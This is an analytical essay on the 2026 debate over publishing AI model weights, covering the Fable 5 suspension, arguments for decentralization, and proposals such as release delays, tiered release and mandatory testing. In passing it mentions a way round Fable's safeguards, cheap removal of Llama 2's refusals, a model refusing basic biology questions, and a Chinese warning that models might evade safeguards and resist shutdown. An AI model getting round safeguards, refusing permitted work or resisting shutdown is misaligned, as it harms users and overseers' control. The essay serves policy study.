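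According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order did not explain the danger in any detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the method had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with new filters that sent some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the episode as the first time a government's intervention had led to the general suspension of a model.

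Supporters of open weights concluded that users should hold models themselves. "Access is not ownership", wrote the developer Andrew Kew in *Fable disappeared overnight*. In *The AI cold war*, the European developer artificialcode recommended weights that you hold yourself because "no directive can revoke" them. inno3 adds that published models are in principle outside the export rules that stopped Fable. The French AI and Digital Council warned in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that such cut-offs were becoming normal. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the order and argued that advanced AI should not belong only to people whom a government allows to use it, according to an article reproduced on kapook.pages.dev. For the first few days, however, Z.ai offered the model only to paying subscribers.

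The case is good evidence that closed models make their users dependent. But it also shows a power that safety advocates want somebody to have. If Fable had been as dangerous as officials apparently feared, shutting it down within five hours would have been a success. No order could have shut down GLM-5.2 after Z.ai published its weights, which protects its users from losing access but also leaves the government unable to stop the model if it proves dangerous.

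People who fear AI did not defend how the government used this power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI could kill everyone, called the order a "fiasco" in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #4*, partly because the National Security Agency also lost its access to Mythos. Anthropic objected to a vague order based on weak evidence, but said in the same statement that a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process. Such a process would satisfy Anthropic but not someone who shares Alexander's worry about serfs, because the model would still be gone after a fair hearing. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, therefore overstates the similarity in saying that Anthropic made the open-weights letter's argument on its own behalf.

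Companies also use this power without being ordered to. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it had made the model give worse answers to questions about building powerful AI. After the model came back, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions.

But a company that can refuse its customers can also refuse a government. In February 2026, Anthropic declined to give the Pentagon a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon called the company a "supply-chain risk" and stopped using its products. If Anthropic had published the weights, the Pentagon could have removed the guardrails itself. Dispersing control takes power from the companies, but it also removes any check a principled company might place on a stronger institution.

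### Speech and the fear of gatekeepers

Alexander describes the restrictions on closed models as increasingly like those of a nanny state. A company's rules about what its model will discuss limit what people who write, read and search with AI can easily say or find out. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants open models partly as protection against government interference with access to information. It thinks the greater risk at present is that government restrictions on open models would harm innovation and liberty.

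Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, gives a reason for protecting offensive speech that might extend to AI models. In his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", which Nielsen quotes at length, he accepts that offence causes real pain and that some people might rather be punched than offended. But he thinks a society's attempt to agree on which offences deserve punishment can do far more damage than the offences themselves, so it is better to tolerate "certain kinds of weirdos and jerks" for the sake of freedom.

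Buterin is defending a rule, which is useful because it saves people from arguing about every case. The rule works well for a model that writes crude jokes or unpopular political essays, but badly for one that writes a working attack on a hospital's computers, which does damage whether or not anyone takes offence.

### Many experiments

The founders of e/acc value decentralization because they think it finds better answers. Beff argued in 2022 that authorities see only part of what is happening, that information decays as it moves up a hierarchy, and that corruption at the top harms the whole hierarchy. He thought even a government that saw everything would fail, because it would have to reduce a chaotic society to theories simple enough for humans to understand. He imagined an archipelago of small states with different rules, competing for members and money until several workable kinds survived.

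Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, takes a similar argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek. The knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among the people who buy and sell, so no planner can have it all. "Decentralization harnesses complexity for the benefit of everyone; centralization will starve you to death", he writes. Applied to open weights, the argument is that a laboratory has to guess what millions of people need, whereas people who hold the weights know their own work and can try thousands of adaptations. Most will be useless, but some will be valuable, such as llama.cpp, a program for running Llama models on personal computers that Meta had not planned.

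Beff defends decentralization as a means to the growth of civilization and intelligence, and Andreessen defends it as a means to growth and abundance. If someone proved that a single laboratory would reach those goals faster, neither text would give much reason to prefer many laboratories. Andreessen's argument does not require open weights, since five companies that sell access to closed models also make a market. His manifesto doesn't mention open source.

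Beff also doesn't explain why people should want what the universe favours. One reader answered him with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the soil. Judging by these two texts, Alexander comes closer than the accelerationists to valuing decentralization for its own sake, though he is neutral about open weights.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

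Buterin agrees with accelerationists that technology has done enormous good and that delay does harm, and with safety advocates that AI might cause human extinction. He objects that too many plans from both sides give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and rely on that group to behave well. He pointed out that OpenAI was then serving more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees. He feared that the same kind of technology might let a board of five people rule a country, with an army of robots removing the need for soldiers who might refuse an order.

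Vitalik Buterin called his alternative d/acc. The "d" stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and "differential", which means speeding up some technologies more than others. He favours technologies that let people protect themselves without relying on a large central protector. His model is Switzerland, which he thinks has stayed unusually free because it is easy to trade with and hard to invade. He wrote that the philosophy would apply "even in worlds where AI risk concerns turn out to be largely unfounded". *Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, 2025) still gives decentralization and democracy the same standing as defence.

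Buterin therefore values dispersed control apart from its effect on risk. But he doubts that having many AIs would keep control dispersed. He wrote that many markets become monopolies on their own, and that if AI systems learn to improve themselves, the strongest may gain a lead that nothing can reverse.

In nine Twitter polls, Buterin asked whether people would rather see one group monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see AI delayed by ten years for everyone. The group varied between polls and might be a company, a government or an international body. A majority chose the delay every time, by at least two to one in seven of the polls. As Nielsen points out, Buterin's followers are largely people who want alternatives to state-run money, so the polls are weak evidence of public opinion. But they do suggest that people who care most about decentralization may give up acceleration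 to get it.

Buterin's philosophy does not directly settle how to treat a particular set of weights. A program that only repairs software is easy to classify as defensive, but a model that helps with both vaccines and viruses is not. Nielsen thinks most technologies are hard to classify, since even a vaccine gives a group that can withhold it power over others.

He also has a deeper objection. There may be undiscovered technologies, which he calls "recipes for ruin", that are cheap and easy to make and could destroy civilization. Nobody could govern such a technology once the recipe was public, so the only protection would be not to know it. He thinks faster work on defence would be a good start but would not solve this problem. He finds Buterin's approach very sensible if no such recipe exists.

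### Three questions for both sides

People rarely announce which of their reasons carries the weight, so it helps to ask what would change their minds:

- Would a supporter still favour release if somebody showed that the added risk was large? If so, the supporter's reason is not a low estimate of risk.
- Would an opponent accept release if somebody showed that the added risk was small? If not, the opponent dislikes openness for some other reason.
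- Does the speaker also object to other concentrations of power? A person who objects only to the ones that get in their way probably cares more about the obstacle than about power.

| | Release if the added risk were large? | Release if it were small? | Other concentrations of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Hotz | Yes, even in an extreme case, since prevention would take "some unbelievable degree of tyranny" | Yes | Would cap any organization's share of computing power |
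| Marc Andreessen | Silent; he denies the premise: "AI isn't nukes, it's math" | Yes | Names "regulatory capture, monopolies, cartels" as enemies |
| Guillaume Verdon (Beff) | Unclear; he allowed that banning some technologies might be right | Yes, by implication | Objects to governments: "top-down control is not fault-tolerant" |
| Vitalik Buterin | Silent on weights, but with AI "it is worth being uniquely careful" | Yes, by implication | Objects to any small group with "extreme and opaque power" |
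| Mark Zuckerberg | No; Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source" | Yes | Objects to rival laboratories; silent on Meta's own hold on advertising |
| Scott Alexander | For a while, despite "billion-dollar hacks or anthrax deaths" | Yes; "we owe them the chance to try" | Fears that people will become "corporate serfs" |
| Dario Amodei | No | Yes; such models are "a public good" | Fears authoritarian states; Anthropic would let a government block unsafe releases |
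| Elizabeth Seger | No, "at least initially" | Yes | Thinks that preventing concentrated power is the clearest argument for open models |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | No; open frontier models are "Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This" | Probably, since he objects to frontier models | Called the Fable order a "fiasco" |
| Vinod Khosla | No; "would you open source the manhattan project?" | Yes; he supported open-source software | Fears China; wanted Washington to help protect the leading laboratories |

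The large-risk column has the most gaps, and only Hotz answers with an unqualified yes. Andreessen has always replied that the danger is unreal or that everyone will have the technology anyway. That may be his honest estimate, or he may have settled on it because it supports a conclusion he holds for other reasons. Nothing he has said in these exchanges shows which.

The critics are clearer, and all those named here would accept some open models. This counts against the accelerationists' charge that critics want to control AI for its own sake. But the critics seldom say how small the risk would have to be for them to accept a release. A critic who asks for another test after every reassuring result would be hard to distinguish from one who opposes release on principle.

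Self-interest makes the question about other kinds of power harder to answer. Andreessen calls monopolies an enemy but writes that markets prevent them, so he has little reason to worry about a large company unless it gets help from the state. He describes his outlook as "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Meyer (2023) has good reason to disagree in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, since the manifesto lists socialism, bureaucracy and central planning among its enemies.

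The programmer Armin Ronacher is more consistent, criticizing both Anthropic for restricting what people may do with Mythos and Fable and Apple for deciding who may access the data on a customer's phone. He thinks both companies present restrictions that suit them as protection for their users, though he allows that some may be defensible.

After the Fable order, the policy analyst Dean Ball offered a good test for the American right. He asked people to imagine what they would have said if a President Kamala Harris had restricted Grok, Elon Musk's model, indefinitely and without giving a reason. Anyone who would have protested then but kept quiet in June 2026 would have been objecting to Harris rather than to a president's power to restrict AI models.

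### Caution before irreversible acts

Many safety advocates think people should be reluctant to do anything they cannot undo, especially when strangers would bear the consequences. Like the belief that decentralization is good in itself, this view can persist even if the evidence changes. Someone may feel that a company has no right to expose the public to even a small chance of catastrophe without asking.

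Judging by the table, the named critics would be less cautious if the risk were small, so for most of them caution is a response to danger rather than a taboo. Andreessen opposes caution just as firmly. He calls the Precautionary Principle, the rule that a technology should be held back until there is good evidence that it is safe, "deeply immoral", and he blames it for the failure to build more nuclear power stations.

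Caution is harder to apply consistently because publishing weights is not the only irreversible act. Andreessen argues that slowing AI will let people die whom it could have saved, and compares this to murder. The comparison assumes that AI would have saved them, but he is right that the deaths would be permanent. Power can also become permanent. Buterin fears that once machines are stronger than people, no force will be able to restore the balance, and Amodei fears an authoritarian government with lasting military superiority. Anyone who opposes publishing weights because it is irreversible should worry at least as much about an irreversible monopoly.

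The companies that warn about open weights face the same question, because they keep training stronger closed models. They can answer that a closed model can be withdrawn, and the Fable episode supports this. But withdrawing a model doesn't end the competition it contributes to, which no single company can stop. Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky would reply that they object to that competition as well.

### A price or a limit

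Someone who values decentralization can treat it in two ways. One is to weigh it against harm like any other benefit. Suppose releasing a model brings 10 units of ordinary benefit and someone thinks the dispersal of control is worth another 20. That person favours release until the expected harm exceeds 30, while someone who gives dispersal no value stops at 10. If the expected harm is between 10 and 30, the two will disagree about release even if they agree about every fact.

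The other way is to treat decentralization as a limit on what anyone may do, as many people treat freedom of speech. A court that protects an offensive pamphlet does not ask whether the pamphlet does more good than harm. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits "side constraints". He left open whether people may break them to prevent a moral catastrophe, and most people who defend free speech probably think they may. In the example, a person with such a limit might favour release at a harm of 50 or even 500, but not at 5,000, while Hotz seems to set no maximum.

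By Beff's own reasoning, competition and variety are good because they help civilization grow, so the variety a release adds can't justify it if the release might end civilization. But he also writes in his notes that e/acc has no special allegiance to biological life. He might therefore see a catastrophe that killed people but left intelligent machines thriving as a smaller loss than almost anybody else would, although he doesn't say that he would accept one.

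Decentralization also constrains different people when it is treated as a limit than when it is weighed against harms. The right to publish a pamphlet stops the government from banning it but does not oblige anyone to write one. Treated as a limit, decentralization would likewise forbid a ban on open weights but leave Anthropic free to keep its own weights private. Alexander's yeomen need more than that, because they own nothing unless somebody chooses to publish. Anyone who wants them to exist therefore has to treat decentralization as a good to bring about and say how much harm it is worth.

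If supporters of open weights treat the freedom to publish as absolute, safety advocates can likewise refuse to allow any release that might kill a great many people. The two positions conflict if somebody wants to publish such a model. Mowshowitz argues in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let anyone publish any model they like, whatever happens, and deal with catastrophic risks. "Pick at most one", he writes. Supporters of open weights can reply that the conflict is theoretical until such a model exists. That reply is fair for the models of 2023, but it gets weaker each year as models improve.

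Most people on both sides would probably accept a limit, but someone has to decide when a model has reached it. A company making that decision may be judging its own product, and a government would need the kind of authority that Buterin distrusts and that Washington used clumsily against Fable.

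## What each side asks of governments and developers

The proposals before governments and developers differ mainly in who decides when a model is too dangerous to publish, and how early. The mildest would help developers publish and leave the choice to them. The harshest would stop Americans from using whole families of Chinese models. How much a proposal can achieve also depends on whether it binds developers in other countries and whether it affects weights that are already public.

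### Support without restriction

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, says that the decision to open a model belongs to the developer, but that the government should create conditions that favour openness. The administration wanted start-ups and universities to be able to rent computing power without long contracts, and small businesses to adopt open models. It also wanted CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to check whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's positions.

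Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, wants to write some of this into law. His Open-Source AI Leadership Act would have the Department of Commerce look for obstacles to the use of American open models and develop policies to remove them. According to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the department would also publish assessments of models from "foreign adversaries", covering data security, censorship, weak safeguards and help with weapons. The subcommittee passed the bill on 1 September. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026) lists it as introduced five days earlier.

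According to the office's summary, Commerce would compare American and foreign models on cost, adoption and performance, but would check only the foreign ones for misuse. Safety advocates have reason to object, since anyone can remove the safeguards from an American model too. In China's state-run Global Times, *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* accused Congress of double standards for promoting open AI while publicizing the risks of other countries' models.

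Some people want governments to support safer open models in particular. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make these models a national priority or cede the field to China. The Manhattan Institute proposes letting laboratories cooperate on security if they also publish models. It says models should be released on a predictable schedule, because developers can't plan around one-off releases.

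This kind of support imposes no obligations on anyone, at home or abroad. It can only draw users away from Chinese models, and only if American models are good enough.

### Monitoring

In July 2024 NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights yet. It proposed that officials collect evidence about the most capable models, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if it crossed one. This could mean limiting access to some weights, so NTIA wanted the government to keep enough expert staff to judge such a case.

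The US government does some of this. CAISI has tested the Chinese models GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and its results are among the best evidence either side has. But it published them after the developers had announced or released the models, and the government has published no thresholds for when a result calls for action. Without thresholds, the government can keep monitoring indefinitely while each new model looks only a little worse than the one before.

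### Waiting for a first serious harm

Scott Alexander thinks safety advocates should wait to campaign against open-weight models until criminals do serious damage with one. He expects enough warning, and he writes in Astral Codex Ten that the public "hates preparing for impending threats" but loves reacting to them, citing the attacks of 11 September 2001, Covid and the Hugging Face break-in. He argues that open weights have strong and sincere supporters, so a campaign now would fail and use up goodwill that the safety movement should save for the danger of an AI takeover. Meanwhile, he would state his prediction openly and support good policies that happen to hurt open weights, as long as the policies' backers admit this effect.

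The Hugging Face break-in supports only half of this theory. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, two congressmen had a bill ready that would let the government order the shutdown of dangerous models. But in September Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said he had not yet seen a serious AI bill reach the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Lawmakers moved slowly even after one of the most alarming incidents of the year, so a ban might come long after the first harm. An American ban would also not stop a Chinese developer from publishing the next model.

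### A fixed delay for defenders

Richard Ngo, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, has a strong presumption in favour of open source. He credits it with decades of technical progress and much of what researchers know about the inner workings of models. But he expects attackers to outpace defenders in the long run, because AI may help people invent new weapons of mass destruction and nobody can redesign the human body to resist them. He worries less about terrorists than about a government like North Korea's gaining the ability to kill billions.

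When Ngo made his proposal, open models trailed closed ones by a year or two, which he thought was about right. If they caught up, he would make developers wait for a fixed period in which defenders could use the model, perhaps through the developer's servers, before anyone could download it. He borrowed the idea from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and publish later, often after 90 days. A colleague had suggested a similar delay without a fixed length, but Ngo feared that an open-ended process would "get bogged down in red tape and special interests".

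His condition is now close to met, at least in hacking, where the lag has fallen to between four and seven months.

A delay costs little compared with a ban. Take the earlier example, in which a model brings one unit of benefit a year for ten years. A delay of *t* years costs *t* units if the model becomes obsolete on the same date either way. Suppose the model has a chance *p* of causing harm *H*, and that the delay lets defenders prevent a share *r* of it. Waiting is worthwhile when

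*p* × *r* × *H* > *t*.

| Delay | Share of the harm prevented | Worthwhile if *H* exceeds (5% chance of harm) | Worthwhile if *H* exceeds (1% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 2% | 38 | 192 |
| Two weeks | 10% | 8 | 38 |
| Three months | 10% | 50 | 250 |
| Three months | 50% | 10 | 50 |

If a three-month delay lets defenders prevent half of the harm, it is worthwhile once the harm is about as large as the model's whole benefit. If it lets them prevent only a tenth, a two-week delay may be better. Both camps can therefore argue about how much of the harm a delay would prevent, which is easier to measure than the chance of a pandemic.

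Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 is the closest thing to a trial. No law required the delay, and Z.ai chose its length and the security partners who used the model during it. The organizations with access to Claude Mythos found more than 10,000 flaws in roughly 25 weeks. At that average pace, two weeks would yield about 800 and leave little time to install the repairs.

A law delaying the release of model weights would bind only developers under its jurisdiction. If the United States made Meta wait three months and China didn't make Z.ai wait at all, defenders would gain time only when Meta's model was stronger than Z.ai's.

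### Tiered release

Under a tiered system, the developer decides how widely to release each model based on how dangerous it is. In 2023 Seger and colleagues proposed releasing models in stages, and in 2025 Meta adopted thresholds for withholding a model. In December 2026 DeepSeek, which is known largely for its open weights, adopted a similar policy that restricts the release of weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

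DeepSeek assesses each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. It then assigns the model to one of three levels.

| Level | The model's ability in a dangerous field | What DeepSeek will do with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | Publish after ordinary checks |
| L2 | Equal to or above them, but below the leading closed models | Publish after further assessment and approval by its ethics committee, possibly in stages |
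| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Withhold, unless it can document a margin of safety |

Inc. Russia reports that DeepSeek might delay an L3 model, replace it with another version or limit some of its abilities. The company would judge access through its website and API separately, so it could sell access to a model without releasing the weights.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Cheng Qian in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). All of them seem to work for DeepSeek, although the company also commissioned Concordia AI to assess one of its models independently. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, quotes DeepSeek as saying that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion.

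Defining the levels relative to other models weakens them. L1 covers any model less dangerous than the best open-weight one, so whenever a rival publishes something stronger, DeepSeek can publish more without further review. This is the ratchet that critics of marginal risk describe. L3 starts at the closed frontier, which keeps advancing and which DeepSeek has rarely reached, so the strictest rule might seldom apply. Still, DeepSeek, a leading publisher of open weights, has accepted in writing that it might have to keep some of its weights private.

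### Mandatory testing and the fight over SB 1047

Amodei wants governments to test every sufficiently capable model before release, open or closed. In 2024 California nearly enacted a weaker version, Senate Bill 1047, which would have had developers do the testing. The argument over that bill still shapes how both camps view any such proposal.

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 with the backing of the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. In its final form it applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers of such models would have had to:

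- protect them from theft, and be able to shut them down completely;
- write and follow a safety plan, and hire an outside auditor every year;
- test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a weapon with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage;
- keep the model from the public if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm.

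Wiener's bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere, so in effect it included the marginal-risk test, with public sources as the baseline.

The same rules applied to open and closed developers but were harder for open ones to meet. A developer had to consider what other people could do by modifying its model, and it stayed responsible for any copy that someone fine-tuned for less than $10 million. Stripping the refusals from a Llama 2 model had cost less than $200, so a company that wanted to publish a model with dangerous knowledge could not have relied on trained refusals to meet its duty of care.

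Accelerationists and many users of open models campaigned against the bill, with Andreessen Horowitz among the most active. Critics said developers could go to prison over their safety reports and companies would be held responsible for whatever strangers did with their models. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that programmers would not build on a model that its maker might have to switch off. Meta, OpenAI and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill.

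Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. Safety advocates replied to its critics that it would cover only the richest developers, that the leading laboratories had already promised to run the kind of safety tests it required, and that a company should be held responsible for a catastrophe if it had not taken reasonable care. Llama 3.1, the largest open-weight model of that summer, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold, so the bill would not have covered any open-weight model then in use.

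Wiener changed the bill in response. In June he clarified that developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, which removed Li's main worry for anyone running their own copy. In August he dropped the criminal penalty for perjury, which had covered deliberate lies but not honest mistakes. He also dropped a planned state agency, replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care", and stopped the attorney general from seeking damages over careless practices before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for several of these changes, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but most opponents still opposed it.

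The claim that SB 1047 would have ended open source was false for the models of 2024. But for a future model that could help make a weapon, the duty to account for cheap fine-tuning might well have amounted to a ban on publishing the weights. Safety advocates would have said that was the bill's purpose, though a few of them could have been clearer about it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, although smaller, specialized ones might be as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. His argument soon gained some support from DeepSeek, whose reported cost for the model behind R1 was far below the bill's cost threshold.

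A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It does not require a model to pass a test before release.

### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed rules that would go further than SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue would need an independent audit every six months and would have to publish their risk assessments before each release. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The draft defines a catastrophe as an event that kills or badly hurts more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property losses. For three years,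 it would also suspend state laws on how companies build AI.

The safety part became the FRONTIER Act in July. A revenue threshold would spare most of the start-ups that publish weights, which addresses the complaint that testing protects large companies. It would also miss a small developer with a very capable model, which was Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

After the Hugging Face break-in, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down models, and would require companies to build the means to do so, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill again raises the question Wiener had to settle in June 2024, of which copies of a model such a duty covers. A duty limited to copies on a company's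 own servers does nothing about published weights, while a duty covering every copy makes it impossible for a developer to publish weights and still comply.

Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* argues that developers should test even models that are probably not dangerous, such as DeepSeek's V3.2, because a developer that skips the tests won't notice when a later model is dangerous.

### Measures against Chinese models

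After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Silicon Valley and Washington argued over whether to ban Chinese open-weight models. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source* (Feng, 2026) links the dispute to the models' growing use overseas. People in the administration who wanted restrictions cited dependence on China and the copying of American models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Axios, describes milder options, such as limits on government purchasing and official security warnings. It also reports that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List a year earlier. The list restricts what Americans may export to the companies on it. Downloading a published file is not obviously an export, but fear of breaking the rules would keep many businesses from using the models.

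*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had listed none of these developers over their open-weight models. On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and any outside service that used its model. The department feared sensitive data could reach China, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). That concern applies much more to DeepSeek's own app than to a copy of the weights on an American server, but the order covers both.

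Officials have also discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the idea and said risks remain even when companies run the models on their own machines. Enforcing any of this could also embarrass the government, because one of its websites had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

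A full ban would go further than any other proposal here, because it could make it illegal for an American company to keep using a model it had already downloaded. But the file would still exist, and Amodei objected that the ban would bind legitimate businesses and not terrorists. Few people in either camp have asked for a full ban. Its supporters are mainly worried about China, and some of them would be happy to see American companies publish more.

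### Where the rules stood in December 2026

**United States.** No federal law stops a developer from publishing weights. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published ones, and the Trump administration withdrew it that May. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the testing framework that followed in August is voluntary and applies only to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, although officials might later include an open-weight model that made a breakthrough. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the administration had begun to decide which organizations could use the newest closed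 models, while a White House official said it did not approve companies' releases.

The government therefore checks most closely the models whose makers can still withdraw them. This suits accelerationists who want open developers left alone. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls this a blind spot and quotes two people who disagree about whether it matters. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

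Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte, to override only weaker state laws. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors of all these proposals will have to reintroduce them.

**European Union.** The AI Act goes furthest in binding open developers. Since August 2025, anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based, has had to document it. Developers of open models are exempt from much of this if their licence is genuinely free. Licences that restrict commercial use don't qualify, so Muse Glimmer's probably does but Muse Spark Open's probably doesn't. Whatever the licence, the exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes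 for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Llama 3.1 used nearly four times that many. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents, even if the weights are public.

The European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. It can also order them to withdraw or recall a model, though for published weights that would mean little more than taking down the download page. Someone who modifies a model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original, so someone who removes the safeguards for a few hundred dollars does not. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

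**China.** The 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public inside China and barely address weights that a company posts abroad. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, which found published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent of them. In September 2026 the national standards committee issued a third version of its safety framework and warned for the first time that the most powerful models might evade safeguards and resist being switched off.

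Xi Jinping said in July that the world should "encourage open source and openness", but also that AI must stay secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing models at any time, so it presumably found GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead it to restrict releases, because people in China must pass an identity check to reach a large audience online and the strongest models need expensive hardware. He thinks a cyberattack on Chinese interests is more likely to do so. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, found no guarantee that state support for open weights would continue.

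### What both camps could accept

If everyone in the dispute cared only about risk and disagreed only about how large it was, they would look for rules that impose little burden if the danger is small and help a lot if it is large.

| Proposal | Binds foreign developers? | Affects weights already public? | Who would still object on grounds of risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidies | No | No | Safety advocates, if the models get no tests |
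| Monitoring | No, but officials can test their models | It can measure their danger | Safety advocates, if no result leads to action |
| Waiting for harm | No | No | Anyone who fears that the first harm could be a pandemic |
| Fixed delay | Only where their governments adopt it | No | Optimists, if defenders make no use of the time |
| Tiered release | Only those who adopt it | No | Safety advocates, if the tiers rise with each rival's release |
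| Mandatory testing | Those who offer models in the country | In the EU, on paper | Optimists, if tests are slow or set the bar too high |
| Ban on Chinese models | It bars their American customers | It forbids use, but copies remain | Both camps |

A short fixed delay before the release of models that clearly surpass anything already public is the best compromise. Optimists would lose a few weeks of benefit, and defenders would get some warning even if the optimists are right. Testing before release could win similar support if a public body did it for free, within a deadline, and only for the few models above a high threshold. Optimists should expect nearly every model to pass. The two camps would still have to agree on what result counts as failure, and the July letter's signatories avoided naming one.

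Both sides could also support measures that do not restrict model weights. Howard suggested protecting the machines that print DNA. Safety advocates want suppliers to screen DNA orders, and the Action Plan proposed that federally funded laboratories buy only from suppliers that do. Funding the installation of software patches would help against attackers whether they use open models, closed models or none.

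People who treat decentralization as good in itself, such as Hotz or Buterin, would judge the same rules by who holds the power to refuse a release. A test gives that power to an official, who can be slow, mistaken or partisan. Under Ngo's proposal for a fixed delay, nobody has that power, because the developer may publish when the time is up. That makes the proposal easier for accelerationists to accept, but it also means the proposal can't stop a model that turns out to be catastrophic.

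Either rule would leave large gaps unless China joined. American and Chinese officials now have a channel to discuss AI, and after the October order against DeepSeek, China's commerce ministry urged Washington to make full use of it. A common waiting period for the most capable open weights would be a modest request in those talks, and DeepSeek's and Z.ai's own policies already go part of the way toward one.
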